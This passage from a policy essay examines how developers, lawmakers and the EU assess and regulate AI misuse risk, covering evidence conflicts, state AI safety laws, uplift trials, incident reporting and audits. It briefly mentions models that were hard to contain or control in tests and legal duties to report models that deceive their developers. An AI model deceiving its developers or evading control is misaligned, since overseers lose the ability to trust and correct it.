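McCaslin and colleagues give examples of what can go wrong when companies control safety evidence. Volkswagen manipulated emissions tests of its diesel cars, and the drug company Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years. These deliberate deceptions don't show that AI companies are doing the same, but a conflict of interest can distort an estimate even if everyone involved is honest. Suppose a model is over the threshold, and each of three reasonable ways to analyse a trial has an independent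 30% chance of wrongly placing it below. An analyst who chooses one method in advance will be wrong 30% of the time, but one who runs all three and finds reasons to prefer the most reassuring result will be wrong 66% of the time. Writing down beforehand what result would count as dangerous removes much of this problem, which is why that item in STREAM deserves more attention than most of the others.

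Developers can fairly reply that nobody else has the same access. They have the model months before anyone else, can test it without safeguards, and can see what banned users tried to do with it. An outside body without this access might be more independent but less accurate. Developers can also point to decisions that went against their commercial interests. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or much of its lead for the sake of its mission. The delays in this section give that claim some support, but companies chose to publicise them, and warning that a model is too dangerous to sell freely is also a way to advertise it.

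Giving outsiders access is the better answer to the access argument. Staff from METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture now work inside Anthropic with "employee-like access", as quoted by CyberScoop. They could learn about a failed test before a release, when it can still change the decision. How much this helps will depend on whether they can publish a disagreement that the company dislikes.

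On paper, Anthropic's policy gives its formal external reviews stronger guarantees. Reviewers can't have a financial stake in the company, and they can publish anything except confidential details. But a review is compulsory only when a risk report leaves out important information and covers a model that can automate AI research. A doubtful claim about hacking or biological weapons wouldn't by itself require one, although the trust can ask for a review at any time. Anthropic also promises a yearly outside check of whether it followed its procedures, but following them doesn't guarantee that it judged the risk correctly.

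Employees are another check, since they see more than any outsider. Anthropic promises to show its complete risk reports to at least 200 of them. In November 2026, Axios's *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* reported that many staff at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Much of the worry was about models that had been hard to contain or control in tests, which is a different danger from misuse, so the report isn't evidence that the models would greatly help criminals. But it gives outsiders a reason to ask whether the people who ran the misuse tests agreed with the official conclusion. Under STREAM, companies would answer that question in the model report.

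## How lawmakers and regulators have handled the evidence

The rules that governments have adopted mostly require developers to assess misuse risk, explain how they did it, and keep to limits that the developers chose themselves. A legislature could instead set a binding limit itself. Lawmakers in California and New York both passed bills that would have banned the release of models posing an "unreasonable risk" of disaster, but neither ban took effect.

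### Two decisions in 2024

*Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, a July 2024 report by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), advised the federal government on whether to restrict open-weight models. It concluded that the evidence didn't show that restrictions were warranted, but didn't rule out that they would be later. NTIA also considered it "extremely difficult" to quantify the marginal risks and benefits, so better forecasts of what models could do wouldn't have settled the matter.

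The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) advised against restricting the release of model weights for the time being. It recommended that the government collect evidence, compare it with "thresholds of concern", and act if necessary, while keeping the option to restrict some model weights later. Under this approach, developers could continue to release weights while the evidence was inconclusive.

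Restricting publication affects only future models. If developers publish one powerful open-weight model a month, and officials take eight months to notice a danger and act, eight models will already be public. The thresholds therefore have to trigger a warning before a dangerous open-weight model exists. Tests of closed models could provide that warning, because open-weight models have recently been about half a year behind closed ones in hacking ability.

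Federal policy soon changed under a new president, without new evidence about marginal risk. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the executive order that had called for the report, and that July his administration's AI Action Plan encouraged open-weight models.

The California Legislature had meanwhile taken a much stricter approach in the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), known as SB 1047. The bill mainly covered models whose training cost more than $100 million and used more than 10²⁶ calculations. Developers would have had to test whether such a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, hold it back if it did, and hire an outside auditor every year from 2026. The bill set no numerical threshold for "unreasonable", so a developer whose tests were inconclusive couldn't have known whether a release was legal.

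In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Governor Gavin Newsom (2024) agreed that California couldn't wait for a major catastrophe, but wrote that its approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science". He objected that the bill selected models by size and cost, when smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. In a California State Senate press release, Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, rejected any suggestion that it lacked an empirical basis.

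Newsom's point about size is a good one, but it concerns which models a law should cover, not whether they are dangerous. His message also doesn't specify how much evidence would have been enough. The bill's tests, incident reports and audits would have produced some of the evidence he wanted, although its ban on risky releases went well beyond collecting evidence.

A year after the veto, California enacted SB 53, which drew on the work of experts Newsom had convened. The full text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), does not ban releasing a risky model. It still selects models by computing power, with the same 10²⁶ threshold, but the state's technology department must recommend each year whether to update the definitions. The law does not require outside audits, though an earlier draft would have required them from 2030, according to the California Assembly Privacy and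 Consumer Protection Committee.

New York's law changed in a similar way. The New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), or RAISE Act, banned deployment that posed an unreasonable risk and required test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. The amended text from the New York State Assembly (2026), which applies from 1 January 2027, has neither provision. It uses the same definition of catastrophic risk as California's law, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* points out.

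Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315. The state was the first to require independent audits, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

### What counts as a catastrophe

These laws limit what a developer has to estimate by defining which harms count. The EU's equivalent definitions are in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which companies can follow to show they comply with the AI Act. The Illinois entry below is based on the engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which preceded the signed law.

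| Rule | Size of the harm | The model's contribution | Information available elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | "Mass casualties", or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure | "Caused or materially enabled" | Doesn't count if "reasonably publicly accessible by an ordinary person" |
| RAISE Act, 2025 version (replaced) | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | "Caused or materially enabled" | No exclusion |
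| SB 53, amended RAISE Act and SB 315 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident | "Materially contribute" | Doesn't count if public "in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model" |
| EU Code, cyber offence | "Large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks", with no figure | For example, "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors" | No exclusion |

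Under the three state laws, a developer can't disregard dangerous information on the grounds that a rival's chatbot or other foundation model (a general-purpose AI model) already provides it. This makes the baseline for information unusually firm, since it doesn't rise with each new model release. An agent that carries out an attack does more than provide information, and the exclusion doesn't specify what to compare it with.

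The laws don't specify how much of the risk AI must account for to "materially contribute," whether a sixth, half or some other share, so developers and courts will have to decide.

The state definitions also leave out most of what human uplift trials in hacking measure. They cover "expert-level assistance" only for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A cyberattack counts only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". A model that turned thousands of novices into competent ransomware operators might therefore not legally pose a catastrophic risk if the novices supervised it. The October 2026 theft from Binance took more than six times the $1 billion threshold, but people planned it for months, so on the known facts it wouldn't qualify no matter how much AI had helped them.

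Under the state laws, the company with the hacking model could apparently meet its duties without estimating how much the model helps human hackers. This is a serious gap for anyone hoping the laws will produce better estimates of cybercrime. By contrast, the EU definition covers help to human attackers, and SB 1047 would have covered a model that gave "precise instructions" for attacking critical infrastructure.

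### How the EU Code deals with uncertainty

A company that signs the EU Code agrees to go through these steps for each systemic risk before it puts a model on the market:

1. Collect evidence from tests of the model and from other sources, such as past incidents and expert interviews.
2. Build scenarios of how the harm could happen, and estimate its probability and severity.
3. Compare the model with risk tiers that the company has defined. The tiers must be measurable and based on capabilities, although the company can add risk estimates. At least one tier must be beyond what the model has reached.
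4. Allow for error with a safety margin.
5. Go ahead only if the risk is acceptable. Otherwise, restrict or withhold the model, improve the safeguards and assess it again.

The safety margin has to allow for the model becoming more capable after the assessment, for tests that understate its ability, and for attackers getting around the safeguards. It also has to account for the "historical accuracy of similar assessments", which is effectively their calibration. A company that has never checked its old predictions has little evidence for judging that accuracy.

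Suppose a company decides that a model is unacceptable if more than 10% of novices can use it to complete a test attack. In a trial, 6 out of 100 novices succeed, so the 95% range for the true rate is about 3% to 12%. The model passes on the central estimate of 6% but fails if the margin has to cover the whole range. If the company expects better tools to raise the success rate by half within a year, the top of the range becomes 18%. The Code requires an "appropriate" margin but doesn't say how large it should be, so two companies could reach opposite decisions from this trial.

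In principle, inconclusive evidence should stop a release, because the company has to justify why the risk is acceptable. But the company chooses both the limit and the margin. CSET considers it critical that companies set their criteria in advance so they can't adjust their tolerance just before a decision, though a company can still choose a lax limit from the start.

The company also sends the EU's AI Office a report on the model. In the report, it must name foreseeable conditions that would undermine its justification, compare the risk with and without safeguards, and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Naming those conditions is especially useful because a regulator can later check whether they have occurred.

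A company must normally update the report on its most capable models at least every six months, and sooner if it has reason to think the justification no longer holds. At AISI's estimated rate of progress, the length of hacking tasks that the best models can complete would grow about 2.4-fold in six months, so the duty to update early matters more than the fixed schedule.

The AI Office can now challenge a weak assessment. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, get access to models for testing, order companies to reduce risks, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Following the Code doesn't conclusively prove that a company has complied with the law, so a signatory's own limit is still open to dispute.

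The Office needs enough experts to use these powers well. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report in which the think tank Pour Demain judged the Office's planned staffing and budget inadequate and recommended having at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

### Letting developers set the limit

The three American laws give regulators less basis for acting. A large developer must publish and follow a framework describing its thresholds, tests and safeguards, and must summarise its risk assessments when it releases a model. If a test is inconclusive, the developer does what its framework prescribes. If the framework doesn't cover the case, these laws don't require the developer to hold the model back.

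There is a reasonable case for requiring disclosure instead of setting a limit. A legislature that set a limit would have to choose a number that nobody could defend very well, and a limit based on test scores could be useless within months. Publishing the assessments also lets outsiders find mistakes and gives lawmakers better evidence for a stricter rule later. California's lawmakers found that the major developers already published frameworks, but that not all of them reported consistently enough or in enough detail to protect the public.

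However, fining developers for breaking their own safety frameworks gives them a reason to promise little and to word their promises vaguely. Suppose one developer promises to withhold a model if 10% of novices can complete an attack with it, and another sets its limit at 50%. Each then finds that 30% can. The first would break its framework by releasing its model, while the second could lawfully release an equally dangerous one. In New York, the first could be fined up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for later violations.

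Developers can also change their promises. Under SB 53, a large developer has 30 days to publish a significant change to its framework, with a justification. It could apparently relax a threshold, release a model the next day and explain the change weeks later. The report it publishes with the model must summarise its risk assessment, which gives readers some chance of noticing the change.

The laws' main weakness as a source of evidence is that they don't require developers to report comparable information. Developers can choose the tests, the comparison group and the number of participants. A common reporting format would help a good deal, and lawmakers could require one without first agreeing on an acceptable level of risk.

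### Requiring developers to report uplift

After their hacking trial, Aguirre and colleagues recommended that regulators require AI developers to report the uplift their models may provide. The state laws don't mention uplift, so a developer can base its summary on benchmarks alone. Paskov and colleagues point out that the methods behind current governance largely compare AI systems with one another and often don't measure how those systems affect users. The EU Code lists human uplift studies as one possible method, but companies can choose others.

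RAND's recommendation is a good one, but a badly written rule could make the evidence worse. If every release needed an uplift figure, many companies would probably run a quick trial with a dozen people and report "no significant uplift". Large trials are slow and their results expire quickly, so a useful rule would accept results from shared trials and require the developer to state:

- who took part, which models and safeguards they used, and what the comparison group had
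- the range of effects consistent with the results, including the largest
- what has changed since the trial, such as a stronger model or better tools

The rule should also let a developer report that it hasn't measured uplift. Saying so is more honest than giving a figure from a tiny trial, and a regulator could use that answer to decide which trial to fund next.

### What incident reports would need to record

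Trials can't show what criminals do with a model after its release. Incident reports could, but the state laws require them to include very little. A developer in California has to give the date, explain why the incident qualifies, describe it briefly, and say whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. The deadline is normally 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois.

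The EU Code requires much more. A company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. It must describe the chain of events, the harm, the victims and the model's involvement, and later explain which inputs and failed safeguards contributed. It must also report related patterns from its monitoring, which can include near misses.

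Near misses matter because the worst incidents are rare. The state reporting duties cover harm from a catastrophic risk, certain cases in which a stolen or uncontrolled model injures someone, and models that deceive their developers in dangerous ways. Suppose misuse causes one qualifying incident every five years on average. The chance of a year with no reports would then be 82%. If AI doubled the rate, the chance would still be 67%, so a year without reports would barely help an analyst tell whether the rate had doubled. If the rule also covered lesser incidents, and there were 100 of those a year, an analyst would easily notice a doubling.

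To improve a risk model, reports would have to record things that bear on its factors:

- **Attackers and attempts:** how skilled the users seemed, how many accounts they used, and how often they tried.
- **Success:** which steps the model helped with, which safeguards failed, and whether the attack worked. Failed attacks belong in the data too.
- **Harm:** what the victim lost, including the cost of recovery.
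- **The counterfactual:** which other tools and models the attackers had, and whether they had managed similar attacks before.
- **The denominator:** how many accounts the company examined and banned, and when it changed its detection methods.

No single organisation has all of this information, so Aguirre and colleagues propose a widely accessible database that links AI misuse to malicious cyber activity. It would fill the largest gap in the evidence, but it would need safeguards to protect innocent users' conversations and keep criminals from learning how companies had caught them. Analysts could also use the matched records to compare a gang's results before and after it started using a model.

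The public will see little of this. California is to publish anonymised totals every year from 2027, New York from 2028 and Illinois from 2029. A total of, say, three incidents, with no information about the attackers or the model's role, would be almost useless for estimating risk. New York's new oversight office has the best chance of improving the data, because it can consider requiring additional reports, including information gathered after an incident.

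### What an audit can and can't establish

California and New York require developers to describe how they use outside assessors. From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this requirement as part of a shift away from relying on companies' own accounts. The auditor and the developer can't have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment can't depend on the result. The auditor may see unredacted documents, but the developer can forbid copying or restrict note-taking for security reasons.

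Under the engrossed bill, the auditor reports whether the developer "substantially complied" with the law, describes any significant departures, and assesses its internal controls. The auditor doesn't have to judge whether the risk estimate is right. If a framework calls for a trial with ten volunteers and the company runs that trial, the auditor can report full compliance, even though the trial could have missed a large effect.

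Experts surveyed for *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) favored a different kind of audit, an independent assessment of a model before deployment. Depending on the type of risk, 62% to 87% agreed that such assessments would effectively reduce it. For reporting incidents and sharing security information, 70% to 91% agreed. The survey collected opinions and did not measure reductions in harm. Its findings also can't be applied to Illinois, where a yearly compliance check might come months after a release.

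To improve later estimates, auditors would need to rerun a sample of tests, examine the raw results, and record how much effort the developer put into getting the model to perform at its best. They should also compare the developer's predictions from a year earlier with what happened. One such check would show little, but a public record covering several companies over five years would provide some of the calibration data that the field lacks.

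### Open-weight models and the point of no return

All of these tools work less well for open-weight models. The EU Code lets a company withdraw or recall a model whose risk has become unacceptable, but that doesn't work once the weights are public. A company that releases weights therefore needs a larger safety margin. The Code requires safeguards to be robust enough for the planned form of release, including against attempts to remove them through further training.

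The American laws don't treat publication of weights as a special case. The main duties they impose depend on a developer's revenue, so a developer earning less than $500 million a year can release the weights of a very capable model without publishing a catastrophic risk assessment. California's lawmakers acknowledged that smaller companies' models might become dangerous and require new legislation, but that legislation could come too late if the models' weights have already been published.

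Opponents of restrictions can reply that NTIA's central finding still applies, because nobody has measured the marginal risks and benefits well. A national restriction also wouldn't remove foreign models that are already available, and it would take useful tools from defenders. These are good reasons not to ban open-weight models as a class, but weaker reasons to allow immediate publication of a model that is clearly better at hacking than anything criminals can already download.

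The EU Code's examples of safeguards include a compromise in which the developer offers access to a model first and publishes its weights later. In the months between, the developer could watch for misuse, test how easily people can remove the safeguards, and give software makers time to repair flaws. Monitoring a hosted model wouldn't reveal everything people might do with the weights, but the developer could still decide not to publish them.

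The Code also exempts a model from its security requirements if the model is less capable than at least one whose weights anyone can download. This makes sense, because a thief would gain little by stealing it. But it means that one developer's decision to publish a model's weights can remove the requirements for every weaker model, even if that developer's estimate of the risk was wrong.
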